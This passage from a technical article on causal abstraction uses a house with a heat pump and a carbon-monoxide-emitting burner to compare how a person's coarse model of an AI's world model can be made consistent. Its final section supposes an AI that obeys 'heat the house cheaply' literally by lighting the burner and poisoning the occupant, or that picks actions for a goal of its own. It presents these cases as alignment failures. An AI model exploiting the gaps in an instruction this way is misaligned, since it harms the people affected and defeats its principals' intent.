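They restore consistency by allowing only interventions that include X₃ = 0. The floodlight is then always off, so Y₁ equals X₁ and Y₂ equals X₂. An intervention can still switch each of the two lamps on, switch it off or leave it alone, which gives nine allowed interventions. Each of the nine high-level interventions has exactly one allowed implementation, so no two implementations of the same intervention can conflict, and the high-level model is a τ-abstraction.

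The person can still express everything they could before, but the high-level "do nothing" now corresponds to switching off the floodlight and leaving the lamps alone. The empty low-level intervention isn't allowed, because it doesn't set X₃. If each light is off half the time, the high-level model gives a probability of 1/4 that both rooms are dark, although someone who only watched the rooms would find both dark 1/8 of the time.

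In the house, the same repair would set carbon monoxide to 0 in every allowed intervention, as if an extractor were always running. The equation for the occupant then becomes

Y = (P or B) and not 0 = P or B = H.

Every way of heating the house now leaves the occupant warm and well, so the high-level equation is Y = H. The modeller still has to exclude interventions that switch off one heater and leave the other alone, for the same reason as in the house with two clean electric heaters. With those excluded, the models agree in every context.

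This is a good model of a house whose extractor never stops. In the original house, the occupant is warm and well with probability 0.4 if nobody intervenes, but this model gives 0.6.

Consistency requires a fixed value for C but doesn't determine which one, and the choice affects the high-level equation. If every allowed intervention set carbon monoxide to 1 instead, the models would again agree in every context, but the high-level equation would be Y = 0, meaning that heating would never help.

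### Energy without mass

A modeller doesn't always have to hold the hidden variable at one value. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the low-level model describes an object by its mass m, velocity v and height h. The high-level model describes it by its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Neither model has any causal links between its variables. The high-level model leaves out mass, which is a human concept.

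Setting the mass to a positive value doesn't restrict the kinetic and potential energies, because some velocity and height will produce any given pair. This intervention therefore maps to the empty intervention, which does nothing to the high-level model. But if the mass, velocity and height are all 1, the energies are 0.5 and 9.81, and setting the mass to 2 doubles both. The empty intervention cannot produce both the original energies and the doubled ones.

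Beckers and Halpern respond by disallowing interventions on mass alone. Strictly speaking, that isn't enough, because setting the kinetic energy would still be ill-defined. An intervention could set it to 2 with a mass of 1 and a velocity of 2, or with a mass of 4 and a velocity of 1. For an object at a height of 1, the potential energy would be 9.81 in the first case and 39.24 in the second.

The allowed set given in the paper also avoids this problem. Apart from the empty intervention, it contains only interventions that set mass, velocity and height together, which fixes both energies. Many of these interventions can implement the same pair of energies, but they all have the same high-level result because the high-level model describes only that pair. With this set, however, the person can no longer set one energy and leave the other alone.

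Beckers and Halpern call the result sensible and useful. But it depends on the energies having no effects within the model. Suppose both models also included the speed at which the object hits the ground, ignoring air resistance. Two objects could have the same energies, 2 and 9.81:

| Mass | Velocity | Height | Speed on impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4.86 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.43 |

Setting the two energies would then be ill-defined, even though every allowed intervention on them also sets the mass. The house example has the same problem because the occupant's health is downstream of everything else. Requiring people to set P, B and C together wouldn't help, since someone could still run the pump alone with C = 0 or with C = 1.

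### Prescribing one implementation

Another approach is to allow only one way of carrying out each high-level intervention. Lorenz and Tull's framework fits this idea. They describe a model by the queries it can answer, such as "what happens to the occupant if somebody heats the house?", and define two ways of matching queries between models.

An upward abstraction maps low-level queries to high-level ones, as ω does in an exact transformation. A downward abstraction maps each high-level query to exactly one low-level query. In both cases, answering the low-level query and translating the answer with τ must give the same result as translating any inputs with τ and answering the corresponding high-level query.

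Even when each high-level query has only one low-level counterpart, implementations can still conflict, depending on the type of query. Lorenz and Tull mostly use downward abstractions for abstract queries, which leave the value blank. "Set H to ___" corresponds to "set P to ___ and B to ___", and the models must agree for every way of filling in the low-level blanks. Filling them with 1 and 0 keeps the occupant well, and filling them with 0 and 1 doesn't, but both amount to H = 1. So a single abstract query still covers all three ways of heating the house.

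To prescribe one implementation, the modeller needs concrete queries, which include the value. For example:

- do(H = 1) corresponds to do(P = 1, B = 0).
- do(H = 0) corresponds to do(P = 0, B = 0).

The definition of a downward abstraction allows a modeller to prescribe one implementation for each high-level intervention. Lorenz and Tull usually treat concrete queries with upward abstractions instead, because a high-level intervention typically has many implementations. They also prove that if a downward abstraction holds for abstract queries, substituting specific values into those queries gives an upward abstraction for concrete ones, in which all the resulting implementations must agree. A modeller who prescribes only one implementation loses the guarantee that the others agree with it.

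Lorenz and Tull also describe a milder restriction, which they suggest may be more natural for neural networks. In an interchange abstraction, interventions can set a group of variables only to values that the low-level model produces for some input. This restriction doesn't help in the house, because all four heater settings occur without intervention. If the burner never ran, the restriction would leave only the pump, and heating would be well-defined until somebody lit the burner.

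### Two consistent models with opposite answers

Suppose the allowed set contains only interventions that set both heaters, with both off as the only way to leave the house unheated. The modeller can then make do(H = 1) well-defined in two ways:

| Allowed ways to heat the house | High-level equation | Probability that the occupant is well after heating |
|---|---|---|
| Pump only | Y = H | 1 |
| Burner only, or both heaters | Y = 0 | 0 |

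Each model matches the AI's model in every context for its own allowed interventions, and the definition of consistency doesn't favour either one. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own work, which gives no criterion for choosing among a model's exact transformations.

The second model leaves out some of the harm because Y = 0 covers both a cold occupant and a poisoned one. The occupant of an unheated house is already cold, so in terms of H and Y, running the burner looks useless rather than harmful.

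If the allowed set also includes the empty intervention, both models fail the inequality test for exact transformations. The test requires at least 20% of occupants to be unwell after heating and at least 40% to be well. The pump-only model gives 0% unwell, and the burner model gives 0% well.

The modeller could make either model consistent by changing what counts as doing nothing, as in the floodlight example. If every allowed intervention keeps the burner off, then H equals P, and the occupant is well exactly when the house is heated. The pump-only model is then consistent, with do(B = 0) as its "do nothing". If every allowed intervention keeps the pump off instead, then H equals B, and the occupant is never well. The model in which heating means running the burner alone is then consistent, with do(P = 0) as its "do nothing".

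So the modeller still has to choose between the models, now by choosing a baseline. To avoid this choice, the modeller has to keep the real undisturbed house as the baseline and find a way of heating that is compatible with it.

### Leaving the hidden variable to its own mechanism

Rubenstein and colleagues' theorem on untouched variables suggests a way to do this. Under this theorem, a modeller can drop a variable that no allowed intervention sets, because its influence becomes part of the noise. In the house, whoever does the heating has to leave both the carbon monoxide and the burner alone, because lighting the burner can change the carbon monoxide.

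Let the allowed set contain three interventions:

- the empty intervention
- do(P = 1), which switches on the pump and leaves the burner alone
- do(P = 0, B = 0), which switches off both heaters

The last of these does set the burner, because otherwise the house might still be heated. Consistency still holds, since the occupant of an unheated house is cold whatever the burner would have done.

The person's model can now use these equations:

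- H = U_H
- Y = H and not L

U_H records whether the house would be heated without intervention, so U_H = (U_P or U_B). L stands for bad luck and equals U_B, which records whether the burner would be running. The person doesn't need to know what the bad luck is. The table lists the values of H and Y, in that order, for each context.

| U_P | U_B | Probability | U_H | L | Do nothing | do(H = 1) | do(H = 0) |
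|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The AI's model gives the same values. In the third row, for example, the burner is on and the pump is off. Switching on the pump leaves the burner running, so there is still carbon monoxide and the occupant is still unwell. Adding up the first two rows gives

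P(Y = 1 | do(H = 1)) = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

The high-level model has only three contexts, because the last two rows have the same values of U_H and L, and bad luck never occurs in a house that would be unheated. All the requirements for a τ-abstraction hold. The modeller could also allow people to set Y, alone or with the heating, without breaking the agreement. The allowed set would then contain an implementation of each of the nine high-level interventions.

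Because U_H and L are correlated, observing heated houses gives a different result from heating them. Without intervention, only two thirds of the occupants of heated houses are well. The intervention do(P = 1) changes nothing for those occupants, but in the houses it newly heats, the burner is off, so all of the occupants become well. The proportion of all occupants who are well rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

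Switching the roles of the heaters doesn't restore consistency. If do(B = 1) is the only allowed way to heat the house, nobody is well after heating, although 40% of occupants were well in houses that were already heated.

Of the fifteen implementations of do(H = 1), only do(P = 1) is compatible with the undisturbed house. A causal model of H and Y requires a probability between 0.4 and 0.8 that the occupant is well after heating, and each of the other fourteen gives 0 or 1. The same implementation is the only compatible one for any other base rates, as long as each heater is sometimes on and sometimes off. So consistency determines how to heat the house once it must also hold for the undisturbed house. But it selects the implementation that fits the house's usual behaviour, which still poisons a fifth of the occupants.

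### What the restrictions cost

The most obvious drawback of allowing fewer interventions is that the resulting claim is weaker. Lorenz and Tull write that an abstraction is only "as strong as" the queries for which it holds. They also note that someone with access to every do-intervention could identify an entire causal model, so excluding some interventions may leave part of the model unchecked. In the extreme case from Beckers and Halpern, where only the empty intervention is allowed, completely unrelated models can match. The repair that leaves the burner alone is far from that extreme, but it covers only three of the 81 possible interventions on the house, or nine if people can also set Y.

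A short list of allowed interventions can still be enough. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. Nobody can reach the light switch and there are no curtains, but people can remove the bulbs, so the allowed interventions are to remove one bulb, the other, both or neither. A model that correctly predicts the effects of these covers everything anyone can do in that room, and it would gain little from also covering what would happen if somebody blocked the window. However, the model's predictions can mislead when they are quoted without the list. For example, "Heating the house keeps 80% of occupants well" is misleading if the figure is true only of switching on the heat pump and leaving the burner alone.

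The room also suggests an answer to the charge of circularity. If a modeller removes every intervention on which the models disagree, the remaining agreement is no evidence for the high-level model. Jørgensen and colleagues found the same problem with a rule that counts an action as an intervention only if its results fit the model. Beckers and colleagues invite this objection when they write that restricted sets "retain only those that can actually be abstracted". But they also say that some interventions may not be feasible and others may not interest the modeller, and these reasons for excluding interventions don't depend on the outcome.

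If the modeller settles the list on those grounds first and tests consistency afterwards, the model can fail the test. Suppose the house has a control panel with two buttons. One starts the pump and the other shuts off both heaters, while the burner runs on a timer that nobody can reach. The panel determines the three allowed interventions, so we learn something when we find that the person's model agrees with the AI's about all of them. If the first button had started the burner instead, the person's model would have failed. By contrast, the only reason to require X₃ = 0 in the floodlight example is that it makes the abstraction work. That is fine for an example meant to show that some restriction works, but it would be a poor reason to trust a model of a real building.

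A harder problem is that people may need the missing concept to state the restriction, because the words "heated" and "warm and well" don't distinguish the pump from the burner. They have to find carbon monoxide in the AI's model to hold it at 0, or know that the burner is one of its causes to leave those causes alone. Anyone who knew that much could probably add carbon monoxide to τ, and would then have less need for the restriction.

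But people can sometimes find a suitable restriction without the concept of carbon monoxide. They could go through the fifteen implementations one by one, record only H and Y, and compare the results with the undisturbed house. This would single out do(P = 1). They would need access to the AI's variables but wouldn't need to know what they mean. However, this method can detect only differences that reach the mapped variables, so it would miss a flue that leads into the neighbour's flat. Unlike an understanding of carbon monoxide, a list of approved actions also wouldn't cover a gas fire that somebody installs next year.

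Finally, the AI may be able to perform interventions that aren't on the allowed list. Suppose it controls both heaters and lights the burner because gas is cheaper. The person's model predicts that the occupant will be well with probability 0.8, but the actual probability is 0. The abstraction is still formally correct because do(B = 1) was never an allowed intervention, but that doesn't protect the occupant.

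One response is to enforce the list of allowed interventions, for example by giving the AI only the two buttons on the panel. The prediction of 0.8 then applies to every house the AI heats. But enforcement also prevents the AI from running the pump with the burner off. That action would keep every occupant well, yet the person's model has to exclude it because it fails the inequality test.

A less drastic response is to let the AI take other actions but refuse to translate them. Lorenz and Tull allow ω to be a partial map, so a low-level intervention can have no image. If the AI lights the burner, the person would be told that the action has no description in terms of H and Y, not that the AI has "heated the house". They would get the same message if the AI chose the pump with the burner off. In both cases they would know that the prediction of 0.8 no longer applied, but not whether to expect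 a better or worse result.

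## Averaging, splitting concepts and tolerating error

Limiting the allowed interventions restores consistency. A modeller who wants to keep more of them has to change the person's concepts, average over the implementations of an intervention, or accept that the two models will sometimes disagree.

### Adding carbon monoxide to the map

If a missing concept causes the trouble, the obvious repair is to add it. Suppose τ also returns carbon monoxide:

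τ(P, B, C, Y) = (P or B, C, Y)

This solves part of the problem. Without C in the map, all fifteen implementations of do(H = 1) count as the same intervention, including those that run a car engine or an extractor. With C in the map, five of them implement do(H = 1, C = 0), and the occupant is well under all five. Another five implement do(H = 1, C = 1), and the occupant is not well under any of them. Both interventions are therefore well-defined.

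The remaining five let carbon monoxide's own equation determine its value and still count as do(H = 1), which stays ill-defined because "heated" covers both the pump and the burner. Running the pump alone and running the burner alone now give different values for two mapped variables instead of one.

The person can't avoid this problem by asking for a heated house without carbon monoxide. Under strong abstraction's intervention map, an intervention counts as do(H = 1, C = 0) only if it sets C itself. Running the pump alone leaves the air clean but doesn't set C. Someone who carried out the request literally would have to install an extractor, and could then leave the burner on.

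### Dividing "heated" by its source

The modeller also has to split "heated". Let K be a new variable for how the house is heated, with three values:

| P (heat pump) | B (burner) | H (heated) | K (heat source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | clean |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | burner |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | burner |

If τ returns K, C and Y, the person's model can use two equations:

- C = 1 if K is "burner", and 0 otherwise
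- Y = 1 if K is not "off" and C = 0, and 0 otherwise

This is a strong abstraction of the AI's model. Of the 81 low-level interventions, 54 now have an image, and each agrees with its image in every context. For example, do(B = 1) lights the burner without intervening on the pump. K is "burner" whether or not the pump is running, so the image is do(K = burner), and both models predict carbon monoxide and an unwell occupant. If an extractor is also running, both predict that the occupant is well.

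The other 27 interventions have no image, so the standard doesn't test them. They switch the pump on or off, or switch the burner off, without setting the other heater. Each leaves two values of K possible, and no high-level intervention leaves exactly two. All 36 interventions in the person's model have implementations.

The repair needs both changes if someone can set C directly, because if τ returned K but not C, switching on the extractor would again count as doing nothing. If nobody can set C directly, the split is enough, and the equation for the occupant becomes "well if K is clean". The modeller doesn't need a fourth value to separate the burner alone from both heaters together, because their effects are the same.

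Splitting leaves unanswered the question of what happens if somebody heats the house. The person has to choose between two other questions, one about clean heat and one about the burner. Splitting also loses an action that the previous section's repair relied on, switching on the pump and leaving the burner alone, which keeps the occupant well with probability 0.8. This action has no image in the new vocabulary because it turns "off" into "clean" but leaves "burner" as it is, so it doesn't set K to any one value.

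The modeller also has to know where to split a concept. This is easy with two heaters and one dangerous gas, but a new gas fire that vents into the bedroom could require another value. A modeller who keeps splitting until no conflict is possible may end up reproducing the AI's model.

### Searching for missing variables

Massidda and colleagues' method, published in November 2026, automates the search for missing concepts under strong assumptions. The low-level model must be linear, with independent noise added to each variable, and effects along different paths must never exactly cancel. The modeller must know the model's whole causal graph and which low-level variables make up each of at least two high-level concepts, typically a treatment and an outcome. The method doesn't need experiments or data about high-level variables.

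The algorithm looks for common causes that the incomplete map leaves out. Call the low-level variables that make up a concept its group. A variable outside every group is a problem if it can reach two concepts without passing through any group on the way to either, because it then confounds them. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Check the existing groups. If one concept influences another, every member of the first group must reach some member of the second without passing through another group. If this fails, stop.
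2. Find the concepts that share ungrouped causes. If there are none, the map is complete.
3. Take the smallest set of concepts that share such a cause. Find the shared causes that directly affect a variable belonging to just one concept. Every minimal solution must include these causes in new concepts.
4. Try every way of dividing them into new concepts, and repeat from step 1 for each.

In one of the paper's examples, X₂ and X₃ each influence both the treatment and the outcome, and X₁ influences X₂ and X₃. Combining X₂ and X₃ into a single new concept removes the confounding. If the modeller makes them separate concepts, X₁ confounds the two and needs its own concept. The first solution adds one concept and the second adds three, but both are minimal in the sense that removing any new concept brings confounding back.

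The graph alone isn't enough to choose between such solutions, so a second algorithm uses observational data. Given the weight of each low-level variable in the known concepts, it estimates how strongly each candidate variable affects each confounded concept, and groups candidates whose effects are proportional. For example, suppose raising X₂ by 1 adds 2 to the treatment and 1 to the outcome, while raising X₃ by 1 adds 4 to the treatment and 2 to the outcome. The two can form one new concept, X₂ + 2X₃, because any given change in it has the same effects whichever variable produces it, as the abstract invariance condition requires. If X₃ added 4 and 1 instead, no weighting would meet this condition.

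Massidda and colleagues tested the second algorithm on simulated models with three to five hidden concepts, giving it only the treatment and the outcome. Listing every minimal solution was often impractical. With five hidden concepts, the list reached the limit of 10,000 solutions even for some models with three low-level variables per concept. With 20,000 samples, the algorithm still recovered the exact groups in at least 93% of runs when each concept had at most three low-level variables, and in at least 80% when concepts were larger. With 50,000 samples, it succeeded in 99% of runs on average.

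The estimated effect of the treatment on the outcome was accurate with much less data. Its average error fell from about 0.03 with 1,000 samples to 0.003 with 10,000. Most wrong solutions had split one true concept into several, which still removes the confounding. An accurate estimate is therefore poor evidence that the algorithm has found the right concepts. The simulations also favoured the method by excluding models in which different hidden concepts had nearly proportional effects. When the researchers included such models, the algorithm needed more data and sometimes merged distinct concepts.

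The search would not find carbon monoxide in the house. The house isn't linear, but steps 1 and 2 use only the causal graph. Carbon monoxide affects only one mapped variable, the occupant, so it isn't a shared cause, and the algorithm would treat the map as complete. It would also leave "heated" as it is, because it adds concepts but never changes the groups it starts with. Massidda and colleagues prove that groups that fail the check in step 1 still fail it after any addition. The house passes that check, because both heaters affect the occupant, but adding a concept still can't repair "heated", which merges the wrong things.

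### Averaging over implementations

Another option is to keep "heated" and choose the heater at random. Rischel and Weichwald allow this by using kernels for interventions. Here, a kernel assigns each high-level intervention a probability distribution over its implementations.

To work out the effect of do(H = 1), the modeller finds the result of each implementation in the AI's model, translates it with τ, and averages the results using the kernel's probabilities. If the kernel chooses only among settings of both heaters and gives the pump alone probability w, the occupant is well with probability

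w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w.

The intervention now has a single result for each value of w. But the modeller still has to choose w, so the ambiguity now lies in that choice.

The projected abstractions of Xia and Bareinboim include a rule for this choice. When a concept merges values with different effects, they treat the lost information as noise. The construction has four steps:

1. Split each low-level variable into a part that the high-level model keeps and a part that it loses.
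2. Add the lost part to the background variables.
3. Give the lost part the probabilities it has in the undisturbed model, given the value of the concept and the values of the concept's direct causes.
4. For each high-level equation, put the two parts back together, apply the low-level equation and translate the result with τ.

A high-level intervention then corresponds to a soft low-level intervention, which draws a value at random instead of fixing one. Xia and Bareinboim prove that, under this correspondence, the two models agree on every question about observations, interventions and counterfactuals that the high-level model can express. Part of this agreement is true by definition, because the low-level version of each question now contains the average.

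### Checking the insurance example

Their main example returns to the two cheap insurance plans, which lead to approval of a claim with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Two companies sell them in different proportions:

| | Good cheap plan | Bad cheap plan | Expensive plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Company 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Among Company 1's cheap plans, 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80% are good. At Company 2 the figure is 20%. The probabilities of approval under a cheap plan are therefore:

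- Company 1: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- Company 2: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

The overall effect of a cheap plan depends on how many customers each company has. The paper's main text divides them equally, which gives 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.5, but it reports 0.596. That is the result if Company 1 has 70% of the customers, as in the appendix. The appendix also reports 0.5 in one place where its own figures give 0.596. These errors don't affect the method.

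The weights have to depend on the company. If the two companies had equal numbers of customers and the modeller used the overall proportions as weights, a cheap plan would lead to approval with probability 0.5 at either company, even though Company 1 mostly sells the good cheap plan. But weights that depend on the company change the high-level causal graph. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. The high-level model also needs an arrow directly from company to approval, because the company helps predict which cheap plan a customer has. If a coarse concept has two effects, their noise also becomes correlated, because both depend on the same lost information.

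Xia and Bareinboim also considered letting each case keep the low-level value it would have had anyway. A customer who was going to buy the good cheap plan would still get it. They rejected this because it doesn't define what happens to customers who were going to buy the expensive plan, and because it confounds each coarse concept with its effects.

Under the rejected rule, houses that are already heated would keep their heaters as they are, and 40% of all houses would stay heated with a well occupant. Another 40% start out unheated. If a share β of these get the pump alone and the rest get the burner, the occupant is well with probability 0.4 + 0.4β. As β goes from 0 to 1, this probability covers exactly the range that the inequality test allows, from 0.4 to 0.8. The repair that leaves the burner unchanged corresponds to β = 1.

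### Experiments with images

Xia and Bareinboim tested projected abstractions on images of handwritten digits. In one experiment, each image was red or blue and light or dark. Odd digits were red with probability 0.9, and even digits were blue with probability 0.9. Blue images were light with probability 0.7, and red images were light with probability 0.3. A label named the colour but was wrong a tenth of the time. The high-level model included the digit, the shade and the label, but not the colour.

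The task was to estimate how often the label would be "red" if someone made an image of the digit 0 light. The correct answer is about 0.14, because light 0s are nearly always blue. Ignoring the digit would give about 0.34. The researchers trained three neural networks on this task and ran ten trials. A network with the ordinary high-level graph, which has no arrow from the digit to the label, couldn't learn the right answer however much data it had. Adding the arrow fixed this, and the resulting network also had a smaller error than one trained on the full images, because it had far fewer details to model.

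Another experiment generated images of digits, each of which had a usual colour, such as red for 0 and cyan for 5, and appeared in it with probability 0.9. A good causal model should produce mostly red 0s when conditioned on the digit being 0, 0s of every colour when somebody intervenes to set the digit to 0, and cyan 0s when asked what images of 5 would have looked like as 0s. An earlier method managed this when it summarised each image in sixteen numbers, but failed when the summary was a single yes-or-no value. The projected method succeeded even with the single value.

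It did so by drawing the missing details at random. If an image contains 100 bits of information and the summary keeps 10, the method samples the other 90. This produces a realistic image of the right sort, but not necessarily the original one, which hardly matters for a picture of a 0. Given only that a house is heated, the same procedure would produce a typical heated house, with carbon monoxide a third of the time, so the occupant of a particular house couldn't use it to find out whether the air was safe.

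### Weighting the heaters by how often they run

In the undisturbed house, the pump runs alone with probability 0.4, the burner alone with probability 0.1, and both with probability 0.1. H has no other mapped causes, so the projected abstraction divides each of these by 0.6, the probability that the house is heated:

P(Y = 1 | do(H = 1)) = (0.4/0.6) × 1 + (0.1/0.6) × 0 + (0.1/0.6) × 0 = 2/3

The resulting high-level model matches the undisturbed house, and its answer lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so it passes the inequality test. The answer is a good forecast if whoever heats the house chooses among the heater settings in the same proportions as before, as, for example, a new tenant with the previous tenants' habits would.

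The forecast fails once somebody selects the implementation:

| How someone chooses the heaters | Probability that the occupant is well |
|---|---|
| In the old proportions | 2/3 |
| Each of the three settings equally often | 1/3 |
| Always the pump alone | 1 |
| Always the burner | 0 |

The person's model predicts two thirds in every row, because all four policies count as heating the house. If an AI chooses the heater to serve a goal of its own, it need not keep to the old proportions.

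The average can also go out of date without anyone choosing deliberately. Suppose gas becomes cheap and the burner runs in 60% of houses instead of 20%, while the pump still runs in half of them and both heaters work as before. Now 80% of houses are heated, and the pump alone heats 20% of all houses, so the weighted answer falls from 2/3 to 1/4.

The insurance example suggests a partial remedy. If the person's model included who controls the heating, the weights could depend on that, just as the insurance weights depend on which company sells the plan. The prediction would be 0 for a landlord who always uses the burner and 1 for one who always uses the pump. But this works only if the modeller has already seen how each landlord heats houses. The prediction could still be wrong for a new landlord, or for a familiar one with a new gas contract.

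Averaging is more convenient than splitting because it keeps the person's vocabulary intact and always returns a number. This can also be a drawback, because a person given the figure of two thirds has no reason to ask which kind of heat they mean, whereas a split would require them to specify it.

### Measuring the disagreement

The modeller can also let the models disagree and measure by how much. Beckers and colleagues developed approximate abstraction for this purpose. For each allowed low-level intervention i, the modeller compares the two results that an exact transformation would require to be equal:

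error(i) = D(τ(P_L under i), P_H under ω(i))

D is a measure of how different two distributions are. The worst-case error is the largest error(i) for any allowed intervention. The average error weights each one by its probability q(i):

average error = Σ q(i) × error(i)

For the house, let D be the difference between the two models' probabilities that the occupant is well, and let q be the proportions in which the three heater settings occur without intervention. The table gives the errors for three possible predictions about do(H = 1). Its last column averages the square of D, so large errors count for more.

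| Predicted probability that the occupant is well | Worst-case error | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Minimising the average error and minimising the worst-case error lead to different predictions. The average error is lowest for the model in which heating always works, because that is true in the most common setting. This model ignores the burner completely, and its worst-case error is as large as possible.

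The pump leads to a probability of 1 and the burner to a probability of 0, so any prediction has a worst-case error of at least 0.5. In general, if D is a proper distance, the worst-case error is at least half the distance between the results of any two implementations. If improving the high-level equations doesn't reduce the worst-case error, an intervention may be ill-defined.

Rischel and Weichwald require that when a modeller simplifies in stages, the total error is at most the sum of the errors of the stages. This helps to identify which stage caused an error. In the house example, dropping carbon monoxide has an error of 0 as long as nobody sets it directly, so merging the heaters accounts for the whole worst-case error of 0.5.

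Tolerating error makes sense when implementations differ only slightly. If the burner gave off a dangerous amount of gas in 1% of houses, a prediction of 0.995 would never be off by more than 0.005. Many useful models have errors larger than that. But the measured error also depends on what the map covers. Y = 0 includes both a cold occupant and a poisoned one, so mistaking one for the other doesn't count as an error.

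### How well error measures detect bad explanations

In a study published in July 2026, Méloux and colleagues tested such measures on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, a small transformer and the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor. They wanted a correct explanation to score at most 0.10 after rescaling, and a deliberately broken one at least 0.15.

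They proposed an average measure of their own, the causal abstraction error. One version works like this:

1. Choose a high-level intervention at random.
2. Choose one of its implementations at random from the low-level values that τ maps to it.
3. In some of the trials, also disturb the unmapped variables with random values.
4. Run both models, translate the low-level result with τ, and record the difference.
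5. Repeat, and average the differences.

Another version starts from a random low-level intervention and translates it upwards. Both versions caught all six of the subtle faults the researchers built as a special test, with 100 runs for each. Without step 3, both missed two of the six. Interchange intervention accuracy, a popular measure for neural networks, caught only two. It copies internal values from one run of a network into another and checks only the final output, so it can miss faults in between.

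For most systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to distinguish a correct explanation from a broken one. The gas needed more because its results varied more from run to run. In one of the six tests, disturbing the unmapped variables sometimes pushed the system into unusual states even when the explanation was correct. That raised the correct explanation's error and made the two explanations harder to tell apart.

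Rare faults take longer to find. Méloux and colleagues measured this using transformers that rank the items in a list. They tested an explanation that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest, which happens with probability 1/n in a list of n items. For lists of up to 15 items, detecting the fault 95% of the time took about 2.5n interventions, regardless of the network's size.

By the same arithmetic, if random testing of the house lights the burner in one trial out of a hundred, the tester needs about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. An average measure therefore works well for faults that random testing often triggers, but badly for an implementation that is rare in testing and that somebody may later choose every time.

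The size of the error also depends on how the tester samples the heater settings. Suppose the person's model says that every heated house has a well occupant. The average error is 2/3 if the tester picks the three settings equally often, and 1/3 if the tester picks them in their undisturbed proportions. An error of zero means the same thing in both cases, as long as every setting has some chance of being picked, but a moderate error is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tester picked each setting.

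Méloux and colleagues chose averages over worst cases because averages are easier to estimate from samples. All the high-level models in their tests were deterministic, so the results give little evidence about probabilistic models like the one that treats carbon monoxide as bad luck. The researchers also warn that a low error doesn't rule out a contrived map. A poor explanation may pass if τ is allowed to be complicated enough.

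### Guarding against changed conditions

An error that is small today may grow if background conditions change, for example if gas becomes cheap. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) addresses this by requiring an abstraction to work for a range of distributions over the background variables. Its definition falls between exact transformation, which uses one distribution for each model, and uniform transformation, which covers every possible low-level distribution. It covers a chosen set of distributions.

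Read literally, the definition requires every low-level distribution in the set to match every high-level one. All the low-level distributions must therefore give the same high-level results, so perfect agreement is possible only if switching between them changes nothing that the person can see. Uniform transformation is more lenient in this respect, because each low-level distribution can have its own high-level counterpart.

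In practice, Felekis and colleagues minimise an error instead. They take the set of all distributions within a certain distance of those estimated from data, where distance reflects how much probability has to move and how far. They then look for the map τ whose worst-case error over that set is smallest. The method assumes additive noise and no hidden common causes, and it searches only for linear maps. Its guarantees help the modeller choose the size of the set and limit the error within it.

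The repair that leaves the burner alone predicts a probability of 0.8, based on the burner running in 20% of houses. If that share could be anything from 10% to 30%, the true probability would lie between 0.7 and 0.9, so the prediction would be off by at most 0.1. Such a guarantee is useful because a cold winter or a change in gas prices could change the share.

Robustness to the background distribution doesn't protect against a different choice of heater. Felekis and colleagues take the worst case over background distributions but only an average over interventions, so an intervention with a low weight can have a large error without affecting the total much. They also take the intervention map, ω, as given. In their experiments, the learned maps did better than those of other methods even when ω was partly wrong, but conflicting implementations of an intervention still have different effects.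 If ω also counts lighting the burner as heating the house, the occupant is well with probability 0 instead of 0.8, however often the burner would otherwise have run.

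## What the failure means for giving an AI human instructions and values

A person can use a map from an AI's model to their own concepts to give the AI instructions, predict what its actions will do, and score outcomes by how much the person values them. A missing concept affects each use differently. The division into three uses and the reasoning about the house are this reference's own inferences, while published results appear under their authors' names.

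### Instructions

Suppose the person tells the AI to heat the house as cheaply as possible. A night's heating costs 0.2 with the pump and 0.1 with the burner, on a scale where keeping the occupant warm and well is worth 1. All three heater settings count as heating the house, because H = 1 in each, so the AI follows the instruction exactly by lighting the burner, which poisons the occupant.

People leave details open in almost every instruction, usually without harm. If both heaters were clean and electric, the person wouldn't mind which one the AI used. An instruction can safely leave a choice to the AI if every allowed way of carrying it out gives the same results for everything the person cares about. A well-defined intervention guarantees the same results only for the mapped variables.

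The person could instead ask for an outcome, such as "keep the occupant warm and well as cheaply as possible". If the AI controls only the heaters, it has to run only the pump. The person doesn't need the concept of carbon monoxide to give this instruction, because the harm shows up in Y, which is mapped.

### Predictions

Suppose the AI says it will heat the house tonight. The person can find out what will happen to the occupant in two ways.

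One option is to translate the action into the person's terms, as do(H = 1), and use the person's model. The model that treats carbon monoxide as bad luck gives the occupant a 0.8 chance of being well, which is right only if the AI uses the pump and leaves the burner alone.

The second is to let the AI predict the result of its exact action and translate only the result. If the AI plans to light the burner, it correctly tells the person "heated and not well". But the person can't explain the prediction, because tonight's heating looks the same as last night's in terms of H and Y. Someone who has only seen houses heated by pumps might dismiss the warning as a mistake.

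### Does the ambiguity matter if the AI scores outcomes?

The second method suggests an objection. An AI that acts on a person's values never has to work out what happens "if the house is heated". It can take each action i that is open to it, predict the result in its own model, translate that result, and apply the person's values V:

score(i) = expected value of V(τ(result of i))

If V equals Y, running the pump alone scores 1 and running the burner scores 0. The AI chooses the pump, and it makes no difference that do(H = 1) is ill-defined.

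Christiano and colleagues describe an AI with a similar design. It guards a diamond by searching through sequences of actions, many of them too complicated for people to follow. People judge only the predicted consequences.

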